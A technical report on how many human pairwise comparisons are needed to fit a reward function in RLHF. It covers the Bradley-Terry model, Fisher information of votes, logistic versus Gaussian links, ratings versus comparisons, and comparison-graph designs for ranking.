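# How many pairwise comparisons it takes to learn a reward function

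## Learning a reward from comparisons: the model and the terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result, such as answering a question tactfully. People say which of two outputs they prefer. Engineers use those answers to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to every output, and then train the system to produce outputs with high numbers. Early work applied the method to control problems, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one component of post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

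Human answers cost far more than computation, so it matters how many are needed to fit the reward function. That number depends heavily on the definition of a good fit, and papers use several different definitions.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replies that, as of its last update, the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and that choice is one comparison, which many papers call a "query" or "label".

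1. Collect many such comparisons.
2. Fit a reward r(x, y) to them, where x is the prompt and y the answer.
3. Train a policy on that reward. The policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. It produces answers, the fitted reward scores them, and the training raises the probability of answers that score well.

Most systems add a KL penalty in step 3, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, because a policy that drifts far enough will find outputs whose fitted reward is too high. Nobody has to read the policy's answers in step 3. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count this as an advantage of splitting the problem, because only the reward has to be trained on labelled episodes. The policy can be trained on unlabelled ones, which are much cheaper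 to collect.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward to choices requires some assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. The link function, here the logistic function σ, turns this gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

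The psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled comparative judgement mathematically in 1927, using a normal distribution where the formula above has a logistic one. Ernst Zermelo studied the logistic version for chess tournaments in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, published it in 1952. In its original form, each item i has a positive strength p_i, and item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing p_i = e^(r_i) gives the version with σ.

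Given n comparisons, the reward model maximizes the log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ( r(x_i, preferred answer_i) − r(x_i, rejected answer_i) ), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Each term is negative and comes closer to zero as the model puts more probability on the choice the person actually made. The reward with the highest total is the maximum likelihood estimate. Suppose ten people compare the two answers about South Africa and eight of them prefer GPT-4's. With g for the reward gap, the log-likelihood is 8 log σ(g) + 2 log σ(−g). It peaks where σ(g) = 0.8, that is at g = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. (Ten votes pin g down only loosely, as the next section works out.)

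A reward model cannot store a separate score for every possible answer. Lambert describes the usual construction, which adds a small layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one score. If only that last layer is trainable, the reward is linear, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ is the representation and η is a list of weights, and the fit becomes logistic regression on the difference between two representations. The length of φ is the dimension d that appears in many theorems. It is 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues. Because all answers share the same weights, a comparison about South African politics also changes the scores of answers to other prompts, so each new pair doesn't need its own votes.

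### What no number of comparisons can settle

Adding 100 to the reward of both answers about South Africa leaves the gap between them at 1.39, so the choice probabilities and the likelihood stay the same. The same holds for any constant c(x) added to the rewards of all answers to a prompt x, even if the constant differs between prompts. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore carry no information about whether the model did better on one prompt than on another.

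This is mostly harmless for policy training. All policies face the same prompts, so the constants shift every policy's average reward by the same amount and leave the differences between policies unchanged. It causes more trouble in environments with many successive steps. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, note that standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which use estimates of the reward values, do not carry over directly when those values are hidden.

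The scale of the reward is also undetermined, and this has larger consequences. Let τ stand for how noisy people's choices are, and write the probability of choosing A over B as σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ). If A gets eight votes out of ten, the votes determine only the ratio of the reward gap to τ, which is 1.39. The gap is 1.39 if τ = 1 and 2.77 if τ = 2. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows formally that multiplying the reward weights and τ by the same positive number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. It fixes the scale by requiring the weights to sum to one, and estimates τ from the data. The standard Bradley-Terry formula instead sets τ to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives that formula from a more general model and lists the unit scale of the logistic noise among the assumptions.

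So an error of 0.1 in a reward gap is a tenth of a unit of the noise in human choices, and has no other fixed meaning. With the noise scale set to one, any limit on the reward range is also an assumption about how consistently people choose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the best output to the worst is at most 73%. With a range of 5, it can reach 99.3%.

Xu and colleagues show that perfectly consistent annotators can make the problem harder. Suppose a gambling policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while a steady policy always earns 0.01. The gambling policy has ten times the average reward, yet a noiseless judge who compares one run of each prefers the steady policy nine times out of ten. Under Bradley-Terry noise with τ = 1, the gambling policy wins about 52% of comparisons, so the policies are ranked correctly. The noise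 helps because it makes the frequency of an answer depend on the size of the reward gap, not only on which reward is larger. Xu and colleagues also prove that noiseless preferences between policies can form a cycle, so that no policy beats all the others.

### Three meanings of "accuracy"

A fitted reward can be close to the truth in at least three senses:

- **Error in reward gaps:** the difference between the fitted gap and the true gap for a pair of outputs.
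- **Pairwise accuracy:** the share of pairs that the fitted reward puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the probability that the fitted gap and the true gap have the same sign. Benchmarks for reward models mostly report this figure, which needs only held-out human choices and no access to true rewards.
- **Suboptimality:** the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the policy trained on the fitted reward. This is what a user of the system experiences.

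These can differ with as few as three outputs. Suppose a prompt has a best, a mediocre and a bad answer, with true rewards 1, 0.8 and −1. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses these values in a simulation. The table gives scores for the true reward and three imperfect fits. One policy picks the output with the highest fitted reward. The other maximizes fitted reward minus 0.5 times the KL divergence from a starting model that gives each output probability 1/3, so its probabilities are proportional to e^(r/0.5), where r is the fitted reward.

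| Reward used | Best, mediocre, bad | Largest gap error | Pairs in right order | Suboptimality, top pick | Suboptimality, KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 1, 0.8, −1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Top two swapped | 0.85, 0.95, −1 | 0.3 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Squashed | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.98 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Mediocre sunk | 1, −1, −1 | 1.8 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

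The squashed reward has perfect pairwise accuracy, but training on it under the KL penalty only reduces suboptimality from the starting model's 0.73 to 0.72. The reward that scores the mediocre answer far too low orders fewer pairs correctly and has a large gap error, yet it yields a better policy than the true reward does. That result depends on the starting model. If it produced the best answer once in a thousand times and the other two about equally often, training on the same flawed reward would give an expected true reward of −0.04 instead of 0.75.

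If no fitted gap is off by more than e, the top-scored output is never more than e worse than the best one, because if the true gap were larger, the fit would have scored the best output higher. Theorists often bound the gap error first because that bound gives a guarantee on the policy, which pairwise accuracy does not.

The mismatch also appears in training. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly if it scores the policy's likely outputs almost alike, as the squashed reward does. Normalizing the scores, as they do in their experiments, removes the part of this problem that comes purely from scale. In the simulation by Shang and colleagues, training on the true reward first concentrated probability on the mediocre output and stalled there, while training with the mediocre output set to −1 led directly to the best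 one. They also trained four language models of up to 3 billion parameters with 13 different reward models and compared each reward model's pairwise accuracy with the resulting gain in true reward. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of the metric designed to ignore harmless errors. The "true" reward in those runs was another reward model, so the experiment is better evidence that these metrics weakly predict the outcome of training than it is evidence about people.

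*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its held-out pairwise accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour together, and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute utility. A count of comparisons is hard to interpret without knowing which target it is for.

### Comparisons and episodes

Query complexity is the number of comparisons people must answer to reach a stated accuracy. Interaction complexity is the number of episodes or steps the learner runs in its environment. An episode is usually one answer to one prompt for a chatbot, but it may be hundreds of steps for a robot.

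Papers use "sample complexity" for both the amount of interaction with the environment and the number of human comparisons, sometimes on the same page. Xu and colleagues count the two separately because human comparisons often cost more than exploration, but call both counts sample complexity. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the term for interaction only and "query complexity" for the human answers. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the number of comparisons the "sample complexity of human feedback" and counts trajectory pairs separately (a trajectory is the record of one episode). A review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives step complexity and preference query complexity for one algorithm, then criticizes its "sample complexity" without specifying which it means. More recent work, such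 as *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), uses "query complexity" for the comparisons, as this report does.

### How to read a bound

Theorems on either count usually have the same form: to get within ε of the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ, so many comparisons suffice. Here ε is the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance that the whole procedure fails. Four symbols describe the count:

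- O(f) is an upper bound. Some stated method never needs more than a constant times f.
- Õ(f) is the same with logarithmic factors left out as well.
- Ω(f) is a lower bound. In a query-complexity theorem, it means that no method can manage with fewer than a constant times f on the hardest problems of the class.
- Θ(f) means that upper and lower bounds agree up to constants.

Xu and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons for a setting with S states, A possible actions and H steps per episode, where total rewards are between 0 and 1. For a learner with a simulator, and under some assumptions on the preferences, O((H²SA/ε²) · log(S/δ)) comparisons suffice. The lower bound is Ω(SA/ε²). With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and with the unknown constants arbitrarily set to 1, the lower bound is 40,000 comparisons and the upper bound is about 30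 million. The upper bound on simulator steps has one more factor of H, which makes it about 300 million.

The 30 million figure is a poor estimate of how many comparisons a project needs, because the upper bound covers the worst problem in the class and its constant is unknown. The gap between the two figures is also partly due to looseness in the proofs. The formulas do show how the bounds scale. Halving ε multiplies both bounds by four. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the upper bound by only 30%, because δ sits inside a logarithm, so greater confidence requires far fewer extra comparisons than greater precision. For linear rewards, where a bound grows in proportion to d, doubling the length of the representation doubles the bound.

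The constant in a bound is worth checking because it can hide factors that outweigh the visible ones. Razin and colleagues state that training time is Ω(v^(−1/3)), where v is the variance of the fitted reward over the starting model's outputs, and they list the factors the Ω hides: the size of the improvement wanted, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer, and a property of the network. If those are fixed, a thousandfold drop in v raises the minimum time tenfold. Not every theorem comes with such a list. With a logistic link, the first hidden factor to look for is the reward range R_max.

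## One pair of responses: how the logistic link sets the number of votes

The reward range affects the number of votes needed even when there are only two responses and the only unknown is the gap between their rewards. Suppose many people vote independently on the same pair, and each prefers response A with probability p = σ(g), where g is the true reward gap. If a share p̂ of them choose A, the maximum likelihood estimate of g is ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)). The accuracy of this estimate depends on both the number of votes and g.

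### The Fisher information of a vote

We code a vote for A as y = 1 and a vote for B as y = 0. The log-likelihood of one vote is y log σ(g) + (1 − y) log σ(−g), and its derivative with respect to g is y − σ(g). The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation helps in estimating an unknown number. Since y equals 1 with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is also σ'(g), the slope of the logistic curve at g.

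Information from independent votes adds up, so for large n the estimated gap has a standard error of

1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

Estimating the gap takes more votes when nearly everyone agrees, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there and a tiny error in the share of votes for A becomes a large error in the gap. This outweighs the benefit of the share varying less from one sample to the next. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) derives the corresponding formula for linear rewards, where the information is an average over all the pairs compared.

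Of the two answers about South Africa, GPT-4's got eight of the ten votes. The standard error is 1/√(10 × 0.16) = 0.79, so the 95% interval around the estimated gap of 1.39 runs from about −0.16 to 2.94. This interval is rough because there are so few votes, and it includes zero, so ten votes are too few to tell whether GPT-4's answer is better. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 would take about 600 votes.

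In general, an interval of ±0.2 requires 1.96 standard errors to equal 0.2, which gives

n = (1.96/0.2)² / (p(1 − p)) ≈ 96 × (e^g + 2 + e^(−g)).

For large gaps the term e^g dominates, so each additional unit of reward gap multiplies the number of votes by almost e ≈ 2.7.

### Ordering is cheap where measuring is expensive

Often it is enough to know which response is better. A majority vote gets this wrong only if the better response, whose expected share of the votes is p, gets half of them or fewer. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value, shows that the probability of this with n votes is at most e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln 20 / (2(p − 1/2)²).

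The table compares the two tasks. Its vote counts, and those in the rest of this section without a named source, were calculated for this report.

| Reward gap | Share preferring A | Votes to measure the gap to ±0.2 | Votes to order the pair, by Hoeffding | Votes to order the pair, by direct calculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 384 | no order to find | no order to find |
| 0.2 | 55% | 388 | 604 | about 270 |
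| 2 | 88% | 915 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5,440 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 38,900 | 7 | 1 |

As the gap between two responses grows, it takes fewer votes to tell which is better but more votes to measure the gap. At a gap of 6, a single voter picks the better response 99.75% of the time, but measuring the gap takes a hundred times as many votes as it does for two equally good responses. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number of votes needed to tell which response is better, because it doesn't use the exact distribution of the votes, but it shows the same pattern.

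Measuring a large gap takes many votes because few voters prefer the worse response. The share is about 2.5 in a thousand at a gap of 6, 3.0 at 5.8 and 2.0 at 6.2. Distinguishing these rates takes about 96 votes for the worse response, and collecting that many takes 38,900 votes in total. At a gap of 4 the sample needs 98 such votes, but they are seven times as common, so the total is about a seventh as large.

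In a small sample, every vote may go to the same response. With 100 votes at a gap of 6, the chance of this is 78%, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is then infinite. Theorists usually avoid this by assuming a known limit on the rewards. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that some limit is necessary, because without one the worst-case error of any estimate can be arbitrarily large.

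### Intermediate responses

A large gap takes far fewer votes to measure if there are responses of intermediate quality. Suppose A is 6 units better than D, and responses B and C are evenly spaced between them. People compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, and we add the three estimated gaps. Their errors also accumulate, so each gap must be measured more precisely than ±0.2. This takes about 2,740 votes per gap, or 8,200 in all, compared with 38,900 for comparing A directly with D.

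Adding more intermediate responses does not always reduce the total. One response halfway between A and D brings it to about 8,500 votes, nearly as few as with two intermediate responses, but five intermediate responses bring it back up to 17,600. The total is lowest when each step is about 2.4 units long. With steps of that length, it grows with the square of the gap, whereas with direct comparison it grows exponentially. A gap of 12 would take about 31,500 votes in five steps and 15.6 million directly.

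The saving depends on having suitable intermediate responses, which somebody has to find before knowing the gaps. It also depends on the link, because adding the three steps gives the right total only if the logistic function correctly turns vote shares into gaps at every step.

Recording response times can also reduce the number of votes needed. Sawarni and colleagues model each decision as evidence that accumulates at random, with a drift equal to the reward gap, until it reaches a threshold for one response or the other. Under this model people decide faster when the gap is larger, so response times carry information about the gap even when every vote goes the same way. When the gap is large, the error variance of their estimator grows only in proportion to the gap. For a single pair, their formula implies that about 1,160 timed votes are needed at a gap of 6. At a gap of 0, timing doesn't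 reduce the number of votes needed. They tested the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including preferences over images. Timing is harder to use for text, because the time before a decision includes reading time, which varies with the response.

### When the link is unknown

The link matters because a policy is usually random. One chatbot might give an excellent answer on some attempts and a bad one on others, while another always gives an adequate answer. Ranking the three answers is not enough to determine which chatbot has the higher average reward, because that depends on how much better or worse each answer is.

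Wang, Liu and Jin prove two impossibility results about this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. The first is that if nobody knows the link, the best policy can remain undetermined even when the exact probability of every comparison is available. Suppose 70% of people prefer the excellent answer to the adequate one, 80% prefer the adequate answer to the bad one, and 90.3% prefer the excellent answer to the bad one. Two links fit all three figures:

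- Under the logistic link, the rewards are 0.85, 0 and −1.39.
- Under a link made of straight lines, with slope 1 up to a gap of 0.3 and about half that slope beyond it, the rewards are 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

Now let the lottery give the excellent answer 61% of the time and the bad one 39%. Its average reward is −0.024 under the logistic link, so the adequate chatbot is better. Under the other link it is +0.005, so the lottery is better. More votes on these three answers cannot decide between them. (The proof as printed has the 61% and 39% the other way round, and with those weights both links favour the adequate answer. Exchanging them restores the intended reversal.)

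The two policies in that example are almost equally good under either link, but the second result allows a much larger difference. It concerns noiseless annotators, whose link is a step from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero. If everyone prefers excellent to adequate and adequate to bad, the rewards could be 0.5, 0 and −1, or 1, 0 and −0.5. A lottery with equal chances of excellent and bad has an average reward of −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second. The slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so votes on clearly different responses carry no Fisher information about the size of the gap.

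Both results assume that people compare finished outputs. If people could choose between the lottery itself and the adequate answer, their choice would distinguish the two cases. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting numerical judgements and suggests studying ratings inferred from lottery choices, among other methods.

To exclude both problems, Wang, Liu and Jin assume a known link whose slope is at least some α > 0 over the whole reward range. Their proof uses a number of votes per pair proportional to 1/α², although going by the Fisher information at the largest gap, a number proportional to 1/α should be enough. For a reward range of 6, an error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof give about 60 million votes, against 38,900 from the Fisher information. The proof uses more votes because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much variation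 in near-unanimous votes as in evenly split ones. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) also has a squared factor of this kind in its upper bound for the logistic link. The number of votes needed to measure a large gap directly does grow exponentially with the gap, but for a single pair the squaring comes from the method of proof.

### Logistic and Gaussian links

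Thurstone's link is Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. For any link F, the Fisher information of a vote is F'(g)²/(F(g)(1 − F(g))), which reduces to p(1 − p) for the logistic link. The two models measure the gap in different units, so a fair comparison has to rescale one of them. In the figures below, the scale is chosen so that both curves have the same slope at a gap of zero.

| Reward gap | Share preferring A, logistic | Share preferring A, Gaussian | Votes to ±0.2, logistic | Votes to ±0.2, Gaussian |
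| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 384 | 384 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.5% | 915 | 695 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 5,440 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.99% | 38,900 | 180,000 |

The choice of link makes only a moderate difference to the number of votes up to a gap of about 4. Beyond that, the Gaussian link needs far more votes than the logistic link, because its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), where x is the gap in units of the Gaussian noise, so dissenting votes become much rarer.

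The choice of link can also change which policy looks best. Suppose 70% of people prefer the excellent answer to the adequate one, and 99% prefer the adequate answer to the bad one. Compare a chatbot that always gives the adequate answer with one that gives either the excellent answer or the bad one. The second chatbot has the higher expected reward if it gives the excellent answer more than 84.4% of the time under the logistic link, or more than 81.6% under the Gaussian link. If it gives the excellent answer 83% of the time, it looks worse than the first under the logistic link and better under the Gaussian link.

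Votes on the third pair could show which link is right, because the logistic model predicts that 99.57% of voters prefer excellent to bad and the Gaussian model predicts 99.78%. Telling those figures apart takes about 3,600 votes, even if the other two percentages are known exactly. Few projects collect that many votes on one pair, so the choice of link usually remains an assumption.

### Votes and ratings

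Asking for a number seems an obvious way round the exponential cost, because a rating can express directly how much better one response is. Suppose each rating equals the true reward plus independent noise with standard deviation s, on the scale where Bradley-Terry noise is one unit. Splitting n ratings equally between two responses gives their estimated gap a variance of 4s²/n. With n votes the variance is (e^g + 2 + e^(−g))/n. Votes are therefore more precise when

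s > (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2))/2.

The right-hand side is 1 at a gap of 0, 1.5 at a gap of 2, 3.8 at a gap of 4 and 10 at a gap of 6. Votes measure the gap better for close pairs unless people rate quite precisely, but even poor ratings are better for very unequal pairs. This calculation assumes that one rating takes as much effort as one vote and that everyone uses the rating scale in the same way.

Some raters are generous and others severe, and one rater's standards can drift during a session. Shah and colleagues tested how much this affects ratings in practice, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 100 workers, assigned at random either to give numbers or to compare items. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. If rating and comparing involved the same mental process, the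 converted answers should have been about as accurate as the direct comparisons.

| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, converted ratings | Median time, comparison | Median time, ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
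| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparison was faster in every task and had a lower error rate in all but one. The exception, rating taglines, is one of the two tasks closest to judging chatbot answers. Those two tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other.

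Lower noise per answer doesn't guarantee a better final estimate, since a comparison also gives less detail. Shah and colleagues therefore fitted item values to the answers of five workers at a time in three of the tasks. Comparisons gave a lower squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and pitch (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.358 and 0.350. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

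In their theory, if the noise is Gaussian and there are enough answers spread evenly over the items or pairs, the better method depends only on the noise of a rating, the noise of a comparison and the reward range, not on the number of items or answers. With the explicit constants of the 2014 paper, item values between −1 and 1, and comparison noise of 1, the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better when the noise of a rating exceeds about 100, and that ratings are better when it is below about 0.004. Any plausible value lies in between, so the theorem is too loose to decide which method to use. The 2014 paper's practical advice is more useful. It recommends collecting a few answers of both kinds on items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise.

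The evidence from language models is more favourable to ratings. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* found that models trained with cardinal feedback, meaning judgements of how much better one response is, received higher preference ratings and scored higher on preference-based benchmarks. Both findings can be right, because the Mechanical Turk tasks measured a different outcome, how accurately people judge items.

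*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of fitting a reward to people's ratings. Value regression fits each score directly, while value difference regression fits the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. The paper's model allows the true reward to include an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt, like the constant c(x) that comparisons cannot reveal. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt score 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard prompt score 3 and 4. A reward model that cannot represent the difficulty of a prompt will fit those four scores poorly, but it can fit both differences of 1.

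When the reward is chosen from a finite list of candidates, the error bound for direct regression includes a term for this mismatch that does not shrink with more data, while the bound for regression on differences has no such term. Lee and colleagues also construct a problem in which direct regression yields a worse policy with high probability, even with many prompts, while regression on differences finds the best policy with probability approaching one.

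For linear rewards, neither direct regression on the scores nor regression on their differences is always better. If the scores contain no prompt-specific shift, subtracting them discards useful information. This hurts most when responses to the same prompt rarely differ in the feature that matters. In simulations of that situation, with 200 prompts and eight responses each, direct regression gave better policies. Regression on differences became better as the shift increased.

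Lee and colleagues then fitted both methods to scores for responses by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 800 training prompts. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, the method using differences led to better choices of responses on 200 new prompts. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced the loss from choosing imperfect responses by 9.7% to 24%, depending on which of three reward models supplied the scores. No people rated the responses, and few projects could pay for 64 human ratings per prompt. The theorems also assume numerical scores and a squared-error fit, so they do not establish whether to ask people for votes or ratings. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for a Bradley-Terry fit.

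## A fixed list of items: how the count grows with the list and the choice of pairs

A list of 100 responses contains 4,950 pairs, and the number of comparisons needed depends on which of those pairs people see. In the classical ranking problem, the list is fixed and the items' rewards are unrelated, so comparing two items gives no information about a third that nobody has compared with either. Here n is the number of items and N is the total number of comparisons. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, so we take the rewards to sum to zero.

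### The comparison graph and its Laplacian

The comparison graph has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that people compare. If people compare response A with B, B with C, and C with D, equally often, the graph is a chain of four dots. The graph's Laplacian matrix L has a row and a column for each item. Each diagonal entry is the share of all comparisons that involve that item, and every other entry is minus the share that compare the row's item with the column's item.

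| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

For any list of rewards v, the product vᵀLv is the average squared reward gap over the comparisons. When the ratio of this average to the sum of the squared rewards is small, the votes look much as they would if all the items were equally good, so the pattern of rewards is hard to detect. The eigenvalues of L are the values of this ratio for n basic patterns. For the chain of four, they are 0, 0.20, 0.67 and 1.14. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to equal rewards. The second-smallest, λ₂, corresponds to the pattern of unequal rewards that is hardest to detect, which here is a gradual fall from A to D.

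In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and colleagues use these eigenvalues to bound the squared error of the best possible estimate, summed over all items, for the least favourable rewards within the allowed range. Once N is large enough, that error lies between

c₁ · max(n², 1/λ₂)/N and c₂ · K · n/(λ₂N),

where c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants. (Their lower bound also has a sharper form that uses more of the eigenvalues.) The maximum likelihood estimate attains the upper bound. As before, halving the typical error takes four times as many comparisons. The factor n counts the unknown rewards, and 1/λ₂ is the penalty for a design that leaves some pattern hard to detect.

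K depends on the link and the reward range. For the logistic link, it equals 1/(4σ'(R_max)²), which is 4 for a very small range, 23 for a range of 2 and 41,000 for a range of 6. The slope σ'(R_max) is squared, as in the proofs for a single pair.

### All pairs, a star and a chain

When the rewards are close together, each vote has Fisher information 1/4. For large N, the average squared error per item is then 4/(nN) times the sum of 1/λ over the non-zero eigenvalues. The table uses this formula to find the number of votes needed for a root-mean-square error of 0.1. In the star, people compare one central item with each of the others.

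| Design | λ₂ | Sum of 1/λ | Votes, 4 items | Votes, 100 items | Votes, 1,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 2/(n−1) | (n−1)²/2 | 450 | 19,600 | 200,000 |
| Star | 1/(n−1) | (n−1)³/n | 675 | 38,800 | 399,000 |
| Chain | about π²/n³ | (n−1)²(n+1)/6 | 750 | 660,000 | 66.6 million |

At a fixed error per item, the number of comparisons grows like n for all pairs and for the star, and like n² for the chain. Going from 100 to 1,000 items therefore multiplies the count by ten for the first two designs and by a hundred for the chain.

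The bounds by Shah and colleagues give the same growth for all pairs and the star, but for the chain they only place it between n² and n³. They conjectured that the sum of 1/λ gives the true rate, which they had proved for judges who report numerical differences with Gaussian noise. Lee and Courtade later confirmed one direction of the conjecture with better lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. For the Bradley-Terry model, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama found upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (2020). Their rate gives n² for the chain when the items are about equally good. They measure relative error in the strengths e^r and assume many votes on each pair.

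The chain does so badly because errors add up along it. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat the graph as an electrical circuit with a resistor on each line. If k votes on a pair count as a resistance of 1/k, the variance of the estimated gap between two closely matched items is about four times the resistance between them. Current between two outer items of a star passes through two resistors however long the list is, while current between the ends of a chain passes through n − 1.

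*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves a version of this for any fixed graph that is well enough connected, provided the range of rewards is bounded. The error in a gap is at most on the order of √(resistance × log n), plus a term that depends on λ₂ and shrinks faster than the first as votes accumulate.

If the graph falls into separate pieces, no current flows between them, so the resistance is infinite, and λ₂ in the bounds is zero. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never an item from one pair with an item from the other. Adding a constant to the rewards of both A and B wouldn't change the probability of any vote, as with the constants c(x) between prompts, so no number of votes can determine the gap between A and C.

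A weakly connected comparison graph requires many votes. Suppose 100 items are split into two groups of 50, and people compare all pairs within each group but only one pair across the groups. If every pair gets the same number of votes, reaching a typical error of 0.1 takes about 274,000 votes, because the pair linking the groups receives only one vote in 2,451. Giving that pair a tenth of the votes reduces the total to about 33,000.

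A good design also doesn't have to cover every pair. A list of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, more than twice the number of votes needed according to the table. Shah and colleagues show that the count also grows like n on an expander, a graph where each item is paired with a fixed number of others and there is no bottleneck. They recommend such a graph over comparing all pairs when the budget is small.

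### When the rewards are spread out

The table assumes close rewards, and the ranking of the designs can change when the rewards are far apart. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0 before centring. For a typical error of 0.1, the chain from A to D then takes about 1,790 votes, while comparing all pairs equally often takes 2,590, because half of those votes go to pairs with gaps of 4 or 6, where voters almost always agree. Intermediate responses reduce the number of votes for a single large gap for the same reason.

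The count depends on whether the designer chains the items in the right order. If the order is B, D, A, C, the count is about 36,800 comparisons.

### Finding the order or the top k

Ordering a single pair with a large gap in reward takes very few votes. A long list is harder to order because neighbouring items have closer rewards. With a hundred items in a reward range of 5, neighbours are about 0.05 apart on average, and a majority vote on one pair with that gap takes about 4,300 votes to be right 95% of the time.

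Finding the top k items requires less than the full order. What matters most is Δ_k, the reward gap between item k and item k + 1. If people compare randomly chosen pairs and the reward range is fixed, the number of comparisons needed to find exactly the right k items is of the order of

n log n / Δ_k².

With 100 items and the unknown constant set to 1, this comes to 11,500 comparisons for a gap of 0.2 and 1.15 million for a gap of 0.02. The logarithm appears because one badly estimated item can make the answer wrong, so the largest of the n errors has to be small, not just the average.

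*Spectral MLE* (2015) characterized the limit for random pairs and reached it with a two-stage method. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) proved that two simpler estimators each reach the same order. One is maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards, and the other is a spectral method based on a random walk over the items. The walk steps from i to j more often the more often j has beaten i. In the long run, the time it spends at each item is proportional to e^r, so the logarithm of that time gives the reward.

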